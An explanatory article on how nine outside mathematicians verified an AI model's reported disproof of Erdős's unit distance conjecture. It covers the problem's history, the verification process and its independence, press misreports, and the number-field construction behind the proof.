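# How nine outside mathematicians checked OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture

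## What is the unit distance problem, and what did OpenAI publish about it?

The unit distance problem, in discrete geometry, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. For eighty years nobody proved or disproved the conjecture. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a disproof. The announcement came with a paper by nine mathematicians from outside the company, who had checked the proof, shortened it and added their comments.

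The unit distance problem concerns u(n), the largest number of pairs exactly one unit apart that n points can form. Nine dots in a row, spaced one unit apart, make 8 such pairs. In a 3 by 3 grid they make 12, six horizontal and six vertical. The maximum for nine points is 18, according to the table in MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, which gives exact values up to u(21) = 57. For larger n, mathematicians ask how fast u(n) grows. A row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n, so doubling the number of points roughly doubles the number of pairs in both. The problem is whether some arrangement does substantially better than that.

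### Grids and Gaussian integers

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/5, a dot five steps along the row is one unit away, and so is a dot three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A dot far from the edge then has 12 other dots at distance 1, compared with 4 in the ordinary grid.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* counts the unit-distance pairs in a 16 by 16 grid of dots, giving 976 at spacing 1/5 and 912 at spacing 1/√65. At spacing 1/5, a step of five along a row fits in 11 positions in each of 16 rows, which makes 176 pairs, and the columns supply another 176. A step of three across and four up fits in 13 × 12 = 156 positions and comes in four slants, which adds 624. At spacing 1/√65, there are two basic kinds of step, since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². A dot far enough from the edges would have 16 partners, but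 the total is lower because the steps are about eight spacings long and the grid is only fifteen spacings wide, so many of them run off the edge. In a large enough grid, a smaller share of steps is lost this way, and spacing 1/√65 gives more pairs than 1/5.

| Grid spacing | Partners of an interior dot | Pairs in a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs in a 36 × 36 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 | 2,520 |
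| 1/5 | 12 | 976 | 6,456 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 | 7,632 |

The task is therefore to find a number m that has as many different representations a² + b² as possible, while keeping m small enough for the grid. This is a number theory problem, and the tool for it is the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi. Its squared distance from the origin is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi). So every way of writing m as a sum of two squares a² + b² also factors m into a Gaussian integer a + bi and its mirror image a − bi.

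Some ordinary primes factor in this larger system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). An odd prime factors exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, written "congruent to 1 mod 4", so 3 and 7 stay prime. To make a Gaussian integer of squared length 65 = 5 × 13, pick one factor of 5 and one factor of 13 and multiply them. One choice gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, another gives (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and the other two give the mirror images 4 − 7i and 8 + i. Quarter turns of these four produce all 16 steps in the 1/√65 grid. Each further prime of this kind adds a choice between two factors, which doubles the count. If m is the product of k different primes congruent to 1 mod 4, there are 4 × 2^k steps of squared length m. For example, there are 64 steps for m = 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045.

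The cost is that m grows with each new prime, and the grid has to grow with it. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), links to a ChatGPT write-up that does the bookkeeping, *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*. Keep m below one hundredth of the number of points. Then no step covers more than a tenth of the grid's width in either direction, and at least 81% of the starting positions leave room for it. The product of the first k suitable primes has a logarithm of order k log k, so n points leave room for roughly log n / log log n primes. Two to that power is n^(c/log log n) for some constant c, and this is the order of the number of partners per point. Multiplying by n gives Erdős's lower bound:

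u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c/log log n), for a constant c > 0 and infinitely many n.

The quantity log log n grows without limit, but extremely slowly; at n = 10^100 it is only about 5.4. As it grows, the exponent falls towards 1. The number of partners per point therefore also grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

The Gaussian integers belong to the simplest interesting *number field*. A number field is the rational numbers enlarged with roots of polynomials (here the root i of x² + 1). In this field, dividing a factor of 5 by its mirror image gives (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. This number has absolute value 1 and is the step of three across and four up in the 1/5 grid. Larger number fields have their own integers, where a single prime can break into many more than two factors. The model's counterexample comes from such fields.

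### The bounds and the conjecture

Erdős also proved an upper bound in 1946, with a short argument. The points at distance 1 from a given point, its partners, lie on a circle of radius 1. Two such circles meet in at most two points, so any two points have at most two partners in common. Suppose each of the n points has about d partners. Each point is then a common partner of about d²/2 pairs of other points, so summing over all n points gives about nd²/2. But there are only about n²/2 pairs, each with at most two common partners, so this sum is at most about n². So d is at most about √(2n), and u(n) is at most of order n^(3/2).

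In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to O(n^(4/3)), where the O allows for a constant factor. Others later found simpler proofs, but in the table of bounds in *Erdős unit distance exponent* the upper exponent does not move between 1984 and May 2026. (OpenAI has since issued a manuscript with the title *A power saving for planar unit distances*, dated 23 September 2026, which *Erdős Distance Results for k-Degenerate Graphs with m Edges* (2026) lists among its references. A "power saving" is mathematicians' shorthand for a better exponent. MathWorld still gives 4/3 as the best "independently established" one.)

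The known bounds put the exponent between the square grid's, which is barely more than 1, and 4/3. Erdős conjectured that it is at the lower end. His unit distance conjecture states that u(n) ≤ n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows, so no arrangement of points does essentially better than the grid. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* attributes a sharper form to the 1946 paper. This form replaces o(1) with C/log log n for some constant C, which gives the conjectured upper bound the same shape as the grid's lower bound.

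To refute either form of the conjecture, one needs sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed positive number called the *exponent gain*. Any positive δ is enough, because C/log log n tends to 0 and so eventually stays below it. With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the two are equal only when log log n = 100, and n then has about 10^43 digits. The gain does not have to appear at every n, because the conjecture covers all sufficiently large n and an infinite sequence of exceptions therefore refutes it.

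At sizes anyone could draw, the grid still has more unit distances. Understanding AI shows an arrangement of 1,345 points, built along similar lines to the model's, with 5,916 unit distances. The 36 by 36 grid has 7,632 unit distances with fewer points, 1,296.

The true growth rate is also still unknown. The new construction raises the lower bound on the exponent from 1 to 1 + δ, where δ is a fixed positive number, and Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, quickly showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction doesn't lower the upper bound of 4/3, so most of the original gap remains.

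### Why most experts believed Erdős

The most obvious reason was that the problem was famous, yet nobody had improved on the 1946 grid in any essential way in eighty years. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, cites a standard 2005 reference book that ranks the problem as perhaps the most famous question in combinatorial geometry and the easiest to state. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, writes in the same paper that it is fair to say everyone working in the field had thought about it.

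A result on a related problem seemed to support the conjecture. In the 1946 paper Erdős also asked how few *different* distances n points can determine. If no single distance occurs more than n^(1 + o(1)) times, then the roughly n²/2 pairs must determine at least n^(1 − o(1)) different distances. The unit distance conjecture would therefore imply a near-linear lower bound on the number of different distances, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved one of order n/log n. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, says this had persuaded him that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would eventually follow. The inference is logically weak, because a false statement can have true consequences, but mathematicians use this sort of reasoning to decide what to work on.

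The most technical evidence for the conjecture came from changing how distance is measured. A *norm* is a rule for measuring length, and it is determined by its unit circle, which can be any convex curve symmetric about the origin. The ordinary, Euclidean norm has the round circle. If the curve contains a straight segment, the number of unit distances among n points can be proportional to n². But Matoušek proved in 2011 that most norms in the plane allow only O(n log n log log n) unit distances, and in 2025 Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann lowered this bound to n log₂ n. "Most" here means all norms outside a set that is negligible in the sense of Baire category. OpenAI's paper cites these theorems as evidence for the conjecture.

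The theorems about typical norms were weaker evidence than they looked, and one could have seen this before May 2026. The Euclidean norm is an exception, because Erdős's grid gives it n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, which is far more than n log₂ n for large n. Even norms whose unit circles have no straight parts do not all behave typically, since Valtr had constructed one for which the n^(4/3) ceiling is attainable. The theorems did show that many unit distances require some special arithmetic or geometric structure. The round circle has a great deal of arithmetic structure, as the factorisations above illustrate, and the open question was how many unit distances that structure could produce.

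### The prizes and Bloom's list

Erdős offered money for solutions to problems he cared about. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester and one of the nine, traced the offers for this one in his contribution to Alon and colleagues. Erdős first offered $300 in 1982, for a proof or a disproof of the n^(1 + o(1)) bound. An offer of $500 first appeared in print in 1995, again for either a proof or a disproof, so Bloom concludes that the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem. Erdős died in 1996, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a nonprofit foundation in Iowa has promised to honour his bounties. Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, but Bloom notes that he once wrote that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true. Bloom wonders whether Erdős suspected that he had missed a construction.

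Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of more than a thousand of Erdős's problems, in which the unit distance problem is number 90. AI companies and hobbyists had been using the site as an informal test for their models. By the spring of 2026 they had solved enough of the easier problems that some onlookers decided all Erdős problems were trivialities that nobody had bothered to try. Bloom responded on 16 April with a post half-jokingly titled "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which listed problems that people had studied hard for decades. The unit distance problem was the only one from discrete geometry. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that he pointed out its upper bound had not improved in over forty years. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and OpenAI made its announcement 34 days after his post.

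### What OpenAI released on 20 May 2026

OpenAI published four documents. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. A chart shows the model's success rate on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, and Understanding AI estimates from the chart that the best rate was about half.

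OpenAI's paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, names the company as its sole author and contains the mathematics in two forms. One is the *final response*, the model's own answer, about three pages long and reproduced verbatim, together with the AI-written prompt that produced it. The prompt asked for a proof or a disproof of the sharper form of the conjecture and ruled out partial progress. The other is a longer exposition that people at OpenAI edited, with reorganised proofs and references that they added afterwards. The theorem is that there are a constant δ > 0 and infinitely many n for which

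u(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ).

The paper gives no numerical value for δ. It also shows that its result disproves a 1997 conjecture about sets of n points in which every point has at least k others at a single distance from it, where that distance may differ from point to point. The conjecture predicted that k can be at most n^(o(1)). In the new sets, the average number of unit-distance partners per point is a fixed power of n. Discarding points with few partners leaves a subset in which every point has at least half that average, which is more than the conjecture allows.

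The *companion paper* is the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues. It opens with the history of the problem and a complete proof, simpler and somewhat more general than the model's, which the nine had verified. It also traces the ideas to earlier work in number theory. The rest consists of nine signed comments, whose authors do not all draw the same lessons.

The last item is an edited version of the model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it generated before answering. OpenAI published it as *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which the abstract describes as a "rewritten summary". 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, a Chinese news report, puts this abridged version at more than 75,000 words. It starts with the grid bound and the 4 × 2^k count, then tries and drops a long series of other arrangements before turning to number fields. Readers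 outside the company therefore have the model's exact words for the proof, but only an edited account of how the model arrived at it.

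## Who were the nine mathematicians, and how was the proof checked?

According to the "Statement on AI Use" near the start of OpenAI's paper, the company gave the model an AI-written statement of the problem and sent its answer to an AI grading pipeline, which indicated high confidence that the solution was correct. OpenAI's own researchers and mathematicians examined the answer carefully only after this grading. They checked and rewrote it with the help of AI tools, then sent a draft to mathematicians outside the company, "including several number theory experts", who confirmed that the proof was correct.

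### The prompt, the grader and the dates

The model's task in the prompt is to resolve "completely" the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, which has C/log log n in the exponent. Proving it requires showing that some constant C works at every large n, and disproving it requires showing that every choice of C fails at arbitrarily large n. The last paragraph of the prompt lists what doesn't count, including finite computations, special cases, heuristic evidence and even an upper bound with an exponent below 4/3. OpenAI adds that this was not a judgement on the value of partial progress, since any such improvement would be a major advance. The prompt doesn't favour a disproof or mention number fields.

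The model's fixed gain in the exponent is more than the prompt required. Sets of points with only n^(1 + 1/√(log log n)) unit distances would also have justified answering "no", because 1/√(log log n) eventually exceeds C/log log n for any fixed C. But that exponent still tends to 1, so those sets would not have disproved the looser n^(1 + o(1)) conjecture, for which Erdős offered money.

OpenAI has published very little about the grading pipeline. Using an automated grader to choose which answers mathematicians should read makes sense when a test covers a whole collection of Erdős problems. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the grader approves wrong proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust "high confidence". The case for the proof therefore rests on the people who read it. In an interview for Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, Will Sawin says outsiders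 also don't know how much computing power OpenAI used, how many problems it tried or how it set the system up.

OpenAI doesn't date these steps, but other sources help narrow down the dates. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement, says the model ran "two weeks ago", so around 7 May. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's email reached Sawin on a Friday night or a Saturday morning. Tim Gowers recalls in the companion paper that he first heard of the result in a late-afternoon video call with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, and that he and the other authors got an email the next morning. Alon and colleagues also cite Bloom's web page on the problem with an access date of 9 May, a Saturday.

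These details are consistent if the email went out late on Friday 8 May, American time, when it was already Saturday in Europe. The nine would then have had eleven or twelve days to check the proof, rewrite it and prepare their comments. The email could also have gone out the following weekend, since the web page date could come from someone else's earlier draft, but that would have left them only four or five days.

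### The nine and what each could check

All nine signed a paper whose abstract calls its proof "human-verified". Their separate comments and Sawin's interview describe in more detail who did what.

| Mathematician | Post and field | Earlier contact with the problem | Own account of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Princeton; combinatorics | Heard Erdős lecture on it; co-wrote the 2025 theorem on typical norms | None; writes about the importance of the result |
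| Thomas Bloom | Manchester; number theory and combinatorics | Lists it on his site as problem 90 | Calls the original proof "completely valid" but describes no check of his own |
| Tim Gowers | Collège de France and Cambridge; combinatorics | Had thought about it a little | Says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment |
| Daniel Litt | Toronto; algebraic and arithmetic geometry | Had seen it on Bloom's site | Checked correctness at OpenAI's request |
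| Will Sawin | Princeton; number theory and algebraic geometry | Mentions none | Went through each step and changed almost all of them for his own paper |
| Arul Shankar | Toronto; number theory | None | Read the proof and found it "quite well written up" |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto; number theory | Had briefly tried to build a counterexample | None; discusses how hard the construction is to find |
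| Victor Wang | Academia Sinica, Taiwan; number theory | Had heard lectures on it | Calls the verification "relatively smooth" |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Harvard; number theory | None | Mentions the time the group spent reading the solution |

The class field tower is the part of the proof that most needed a specialist. It is an infinite chain of number fields that grow in degree while their root discriminants stay bounded. The proof also requires certain primes to split completely in every field of the chain. Few people who work on arrangements of points in the plane could vouch for this step. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, two mathematicians at OpenAI, asked Litt to test the proof because he knew some of the algebraic number theory it uses, particularly how Golod and Shafarevich built infinite towers in the 1960s. Litt writes in Alon and colleagues that it "did not take long" to convince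 himself that the solution was correct. He spent much of the following weekend trying variants and improvements.

Sawin gives the most detailed account of reading the proof. He wanted a numerical value for the exponent gain, which the model's proof lacks. He told Gizmodo that he went through the argument asking how to do each step efficiently, and changed almost every one. Reading a proof this way tests it closely, because a false inequality is hard to miss when the reader has to put numbers into it. Sawin found the model's argument wasteful in places, but says there was "definitely nothing wrong" with it.

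Shankar, Tsimerman, Wang and Wood also had the training to judge the number theory. Shankar and Wood had never heard of the problem, but they didn't need to know its history to check the proof. Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample in number fields, so he knew how such attempts usually fail. But they don't say in their comments who checked which lemma, and OpenAI doesn't name any of the "several number theory experts" it credits with confirming the proof.

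The remaining steps turn numbers from these fields into points in the plane and count the pairs. They use averaging and packing arguments familiar to combinatorialists. Alon, Bloom and Gowers were well placed to follow these steps, but none of them says he checked them line by line. They could also judge whether the theorem answers Erdős's question and how much that matters. Gowers says he can't assess the number theory in detail. He had seen the reactions of people who could, so his willingness to recommend the paper to a leading journal is mainly evidence of the paper's importance.

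The simpler proof that the nine wrote out would still establish the theorem if the model's version turned out to contain a mistake.

### What the checkers saw

The nine received an edited version of the model's answer. Alon and colleagues explain in their first footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the model's train of thought. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, published in June or later, also says that OpenAI didn't release the original output. But OpenAI prints the final response in its paper and describes it as the model's verbatim solution from "before any automated grading or rewriting".

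Most of the conflict disappears if "output" means everything the model wrote, including its working notes. Scientific American mentions hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, which can't refer to the three-page final response. The nine seem to have had the same edited version of the notes that OpenAI later published, because their quotation that number fields "deserve a closer look" matches its wording. If Scientific American meant the final response as well, its report could still be right about the days of the checking, when the nine worked from the polished file, but it can't be right about the period since 20 May, because anyone can now read the final response. The Smithsonian statement is also wrong about the final response, though it is correct about the notes.

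Only OpenAI can confirm that the printed response is verbatim, but its formatting errors support the claim. Sets are missing their curly brackets, so {0, 1, 2} appears as "0, 1, 2", and formulas contain stray commas. Such errors are typical of mathematical typesetting code that has lost its backslashes, and an editor would have corrected them, as the editors of the main text did. The mathematics also matches the nine mathematicians' description of the file they read. Both versions use a tower whose Galois groups have 3-power order, and both make many primes split at once. As far as the published texts show, the rewriting with Codex did not change the argument.

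None of this affects whether the theorem is true, but it does affect the claim that the model found the proof without human help. In a 24 May post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the blogger chooses the label "AI-generated" over "AI-assisted", which the AI critic Gary Marcus prefers, out of trust in Alon and colleagues. But the nine could judge only the proof and had no independent knowledge of how it was produced, so their phrase "in one shot" must come from what OpenAI told them. The evidence that the model worked alone is OpenAI's own statement and the prompt and response it published.

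Smithsonian magazine repeats a complaint by Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or computing resources. The complaint is slightly unfair about the prompt, since the paper includes the one the model received. But an AI wrote that prompt, and OpenAI hasn't published the instructions that a person presumably gave that AI. The complaint is justified about the training data and the total amount of computing.

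### The "125-page proof"

Several press reports gave the impression that the nine had to check a very long proof. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) describes a 125-page proof that four leading mathematicians, including Gowers, had verified. Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Just Disproved an 80-Year Erdős Conjecture* also puts the proof at roughly 125 pages and names Gowers and Sawin as its verifiers.

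| Document | Total length | Length of the proof in it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | 18 pages | About 3 pages in the final response; most of the rest explains the same proof |
| Companion paper | 19 pages | About 4 pages |
| Rewritten chain of thought | 125 pages | About 7 pages at the end, in note form |

The figure almost certainly comes from the rewritten chain of thought, which is exactly 125 pages long. The version of the argument the model finally submitted takes up roughly the last seven pages, where the model switches from towers based on the number 2 to towers based on 3.

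This mistake makes the checking look either heroic or implausible. Nobody could be confident of every line in 125 pages of dense number theory after a week and a half, but a specialist could reasonably check three or four pages that rely on standard theorems in that time. Wang thinks it would have been harder to get people to check a somewhat longer proof. Naming Gowers as a verifier is also a mistake, given what he says about his own background.

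### Independence from OpenAI

OpenAI chose the reviewers, contacted them privately and gave them the text. It also hosted their paper on its own website and released it with its announcement. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians wrote their comments "without the company's direct involvement". This is still quite different from journal review, where an editor picks the referees and the author usually doesn't learn who they are.

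If one of the experts had found a fatal gap, OpenAI would presumably have dropped the announcement, and the public would never have seen a companion paper. Any such paper that appears will therefore come from mathematicians who are satisfied with the proof. This selection effect doesn't undermine the check on correctness, since a check is meant to stop a bad announcement. It is a better reason to be cautious about the praise, because nine other mathematicians might have been less impressed.

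The nine mathematicians' acknowledgements list funding from national research agencies in the United States, Canada and Taiwan, the Royal Society, universities, and private foundations such as Packard, Sloan and MacArthur. The Astera Foundation supports Gowers's research group on automatic theorem proving. OpenAI is not listed, but acknowledgements normally record research grants and might not include a consulting fee or free access to a model. Alon and colleagues include no statement of competing interests. Their paper, OpenAI's paper and OpenAI's announcement do not mention payment to the reviewers or confidentiality terms, so it is not publicly known whether there were any.

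The reviewers seem to have had some freedom. Sawin told OpenAI he was writing a separate paper to improve its result, and he says the company was "fine with it". In the companion paper, Wood criticises the lack of references to earlier work, and Wang questions whether mathematicians ever agreed to supply AI companies with their ideas.

The proof is public, which is a better safeguard than the reviewers' independence. The problem is famous and the argument is short, so mathematicians would probably have caught a false proof quickly, and the nine would have damaged their reputations by endorsing it. People have since checked the proof with Lean, a program that checks every step.

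### Bloom and the claim of October 2025

Bloom, one of the nine, had already contradicted OpenAI in public. In October 2025, according to the website Live in the Future, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Weil called them "previously unsolved" in the post, which Smithsonian magazine quotes, but the model had found solutions that were already in the mathematical literature. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that his site listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a paper that solved them. According to the website Mentat, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

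Bloom objected to a false claim about his own catalogue, not to the technology. According to Quanta Magazine, he had started the site in 2023 as a private list of problems and had used ChatGPT to write its code. His objection makes it unlikely that he signed the companion paper as a courtesy to OpenAI, so his signature is more valuable. But it doesn't make him an authority on class field towers, for which readers have to rely mainly on Litt, Sawin and the other number theorists.

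The two claims also needed different checks. The October 2025 solutions were real, but others had already published them, and checking the proofs only for errors wouldn't have revealed that. In May 2026 the nine had to establish that the proof was both correct and new. They searched the literature and found most of the proof's ingredients, some of them decades old. They cite no earlier disproof, and Sawin told Gizmodo that, as far as anyone can tell, no human had come up with the idea before.

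## How does the model's proof work?

Erdős's grid and the model's construction both use prime factorisation to produce many steps of the same length. Erdős kept one number field, Q(i), and used more and more primes, while the model kept one finite list of primes and let the degree of the field grow. Arul Shankar, in his comment in Alon and colleagues, calls this a change of paradigm and adds that fixing a prime and varying the field is familiar in some parts of number theory.

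A rough count in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog What's new, shows why the change helps. Suppose that t primes, all of size about T, each split into as many factors as possible in a field of degree 2f. Choosing between mirror-image factors then gives about 2^(tf) steps of one length, and a window large enough to hold those steps contains about T^(tf) points. With n points there are therefore about n^(log 2/log T) steps from each point. In Q(i), f is always 1, so n can grow only if t grows. Using more primes eventually requires larger ones, so T grows too and log 2/log T falls towards 0. If f grows instead and the primes stay the same, log 2/log T stays constant.

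This count overestimates the gain. For primes as small as 5 it gives an exponent gain of log 2/log 5, about 0.43, but the upper bound of 4/3 on the exponent rules out any gain above 1/3. The count leaves out several losses that also grow exponentially with f, and most of the proof is devoted to keeping them below 2^(tf).

The final response builds the fields before turning to the geometry. OpenAI's paper starts with the geometry, which is easier to follow because the reader then knows what the fields are for.

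### Step 1: many numbers of absolute value 1

A number field usually fits inside the complex numbers in more than one way. For example, Q(√2) consists of the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Replacing √2 with −√2 preserves addition and multiplication, so it gives a second way to fit the field in. Each way is called an *embedding*, and a field of degree f has f of them. A field is *totally real* if all its embeddings land in the real numbers, as both embeddings of Q(√2) do.

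Let L be a totally real field of degree f, and add i to it. The new field K = L(i) is a *CM field* of degree 2f, and its 2f embeddings form f complex-conjugate pairs. Let c be the map on K that sends i to −i and fixes every element of L. In every embedding of K, c acts as complex conjugation, so any number w in K with w·c(w) = 1 has absolute value 1 in all the embeddings.

The finished point set uses only one embedding, but the proof has to control the others too. If K has degree above 2, its integers are dense in the plane under a single embedding, so even a tiny disc contains infinitely many of them. To get a finite set, the proof has to limit their size in every embedding. A step that has length 1 in one embedding and length 1,000 in another would then move almost every point outside those limits. OpenAI's edited chain of thought covers this problem at length before the choice of CM fields,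 and includes the warning that "the bookkeeping may kill the gain".

According to the same notes, the integers of K can't supply the steps by themselves. The only integers of a CM field with absolute value 1 everywhere are roots of unity, such as i, and there are too few of these. The steps therefore need denominators, as in (3 + 4i)/5. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, gives an intuitive reason to expect many such steps. The squared length of a number in K lies in the smaller field L, which "intuitively has fewer elements", so we can expect many numbers in K to share one squared length. Dividing these numbers by their shared length gives steps of length 1.

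To find these numbers, the proof factorises primes in K. In many number fields, unlike in the Gaussian integers, an integer can factorise in several ways. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are ordinary integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. The standard remedy is to factorise *ideals* instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of the field's integers that is closed under addition, and under multiplication by any integer of the field. Every nonzero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way, apart from the order. An ideal is called principal if it consists of all the multiples of a single number, but not all ideals are principal.

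Two ideals belong to the same *class* if multiplying one by some number of the field gives the other. The *class number* h(K) is the number of classes. It is 1 for Q(i), where every ideal is principal, and 2 for Q(√−5). A large class number is bad for the construction because it means few of the ideals one can write down come from numbers.

An ordinary prime q *splits completely* in L if it is a product of f different prime ideals there, the maximum possible in a field of degree f. If q is also congruent to 1 mod 4, then −1 has a square root modulo q, and each of the f ideals splits in K into a prime ideal P and its mirror image c(P). So t such primes give tf mirror-image pairs.

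Pick one ideal from each pair and multiply the picks together. There are 2^(tf) ways to do this, and they give 2^(tf) different ideals. These fall into h(K) classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of them. Fix one ideal A₀ in that class. For any other ideal A in the class, the quotient A/A₀ is principal, so a single number α generates it. The proof then sets

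w = α/c(α).

Dividing α by c(α) makes the absolute value exactly 1. Multiplying A by its mirror image gives the ideal of Q = q₁q₂⋯q_t, whichever picks went into A, and the same holds for A₀. So α·c(α) generates the ideal of 1, which makes it a unit, an integer whose reciprocal is also an integer. But L has many units besides 1, so α·c(α) may not equal 1. For w = α/c(α), the product w·c(w) = (α/c(α))·(c(α)/α) is always 1.

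Different choices of A give different numbers w, because A can be recovered from the factorisation of w. If A and A₀ contain opposite members of a pair, the factorisation contains P to the power 2 or −2. If they contain the same member, P doesn't appear. Since no power is below −2, multiplying any w by Q² clears its denominator.

The smallest interesting case is L = Q(√2), where f = 2, with the single prime 17. In L, 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and 5 + 2√2 is the product of π = 1 + √2 + i√2 and its mirror image. Dividing π by its mirror image gives

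(1 + 2√2 + (4 + 2√2)i) / (5 + 2√2).

This is about 0.489 + 0.872i if √2 is taken as 1.414…, and about −0.842 + 0.540i if √2 is taken as −1.414…. Both points are on the unit circle. Here α already has absolute value 1, and the model's recipe gives its square. The other factor, 5 − 2√2, gives a second pair, so 17 gives four products in this field. It would give two in the Gaussian integers and 2^100 in a field of degree 100 where 17 splits completely.

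Write S for the set of all these numbers w. Suppose that h(K) ≤ H^f for some constant H that stays the same as the field grows. Then S has at least e^(γf) members, where

γ = t log 2 − log H.

The first term measures the choices that the split primes provide, and the second measures how much the ideal classes reduce them. If γ is positive, the number of available steps grows exponentially with the degree, even though the primes and the denominator Q² stay the same. Alon and colleagues restate this without geometry. There is a whole number D for which the number of ways to write 4D² as x² + y², with x and y integers of L, grows exponentially as L moves up the tower. In any fixed field, the number of ways grows more slowly than any positive power of D as D increases.

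### Step 2: from steps to points in the plane

The next task is to find a finite set of points in which most of these steps lead from one point of the set to another. Taking one embedding from each of the f conjugate pairs gives each number in K f complex coordinates. The integers of K then form a lattice in C^f, a regular array in a space of 2f real dimensions, even though they are dense in any single coordinate. The proof uses a finer lattice Λ, which consists of the integers of K divided by Q² and so contains every step in S.

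The window is a product of f discs of radius R, so a lattice point is inside if each of its coordinates has absolute value at most R. A step w moves every coordinate by a distance of 1. In each disc, the points that stay inside after the move fill the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are 1 apart. This overlap is a fraction ρ of the disc's area, where ρ is about 39% for R = 1 and 94% for R = 10, and approaches 100% as R grows. A point must stay inside in all f coordinates, so the share of the window that remains is ρ^f, which is 0.14% for R = 10 and f = 100. The loss is exponential in f, but a larger R can make its rate as small as one likes.

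Counting lattice points exactly in a window of such high dimension would be hard, so the proof slides the lattice around and averages the counts over all positions. The average number of points in the window, N, is the window's volume divided by the volume of one cell of the lattice. For each step in S, the average number of points that are in the window both before and after the step is ρ^f·N. The average number of ordered pairs of points one step apart is therefore |S|·ρ^f·N, where |S| is the number of steps. At least one position must have a ratio of pairs to points of |S|·ρ^f or more, because if every position had a lower ratio, the ratio of the averages would be lower too.

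Let R be large enough that log ρ > −γ/2. Since |S| is at least e^(γf), the good position has at least e^(γf/2) ordered pairs per point. The argument doesn't identify this position, so it proves that the point set exists without giving its coordinates.

The proof maps the points into the plane by keeping the first coordinate of each point and discarding the rest. This doesn't merge any points, although projections usually do. A three-dimensional grid seen from directly above, for example, looks flat because each column of points collapses into a single dot. In the shifted lattice, the difference between two points is a number in K, and the first coordinate of that difference is the number's value in one embedding. An embedding of a field sends only 0 to 0, so if two points have the same first coordinate, their difference is 0 and they are the same point.

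The projection also puts any two points that differ by w one unit apart, because their projections differ by the value of w in the first embedding, which has absolute value 1. The count covers ordered pairs, so it includes each segment at most twice, once in each direction. The n projected points therefore form at least ½·n·e^(γf/2) unit distances.

The proof needs an upper limit on n, because a large number of pairs per point proves little if the set is enormous. Two different points of the lattice differ by β/Q², where β is a nonzero integer of K. The product of the absolute values of β over the f coordinates is the square root of its norm. The norm of a nonzero integer is a nonzero whole number, so this product is at least 1, which means β has absolute value at least 1 in some coordinate. Any two different points are therefore at least 1/Q² apart in some coordinate.

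This makes room for a packing argument. Around each point put a product of f small discs of radius 1/(2Q²). These don't overlap, and they all fit inside a slightly enlarged window, so comparing volumes gives

n ≤ (1 + 2RQ²)^(2f) ≤ (4RQ²)^(2f) = e^(Bf), where B = 2 log(4RQ²).

(OpenAI's paper writes D for Q² at this point and later reuses the letter for the product of a different set of primes.)

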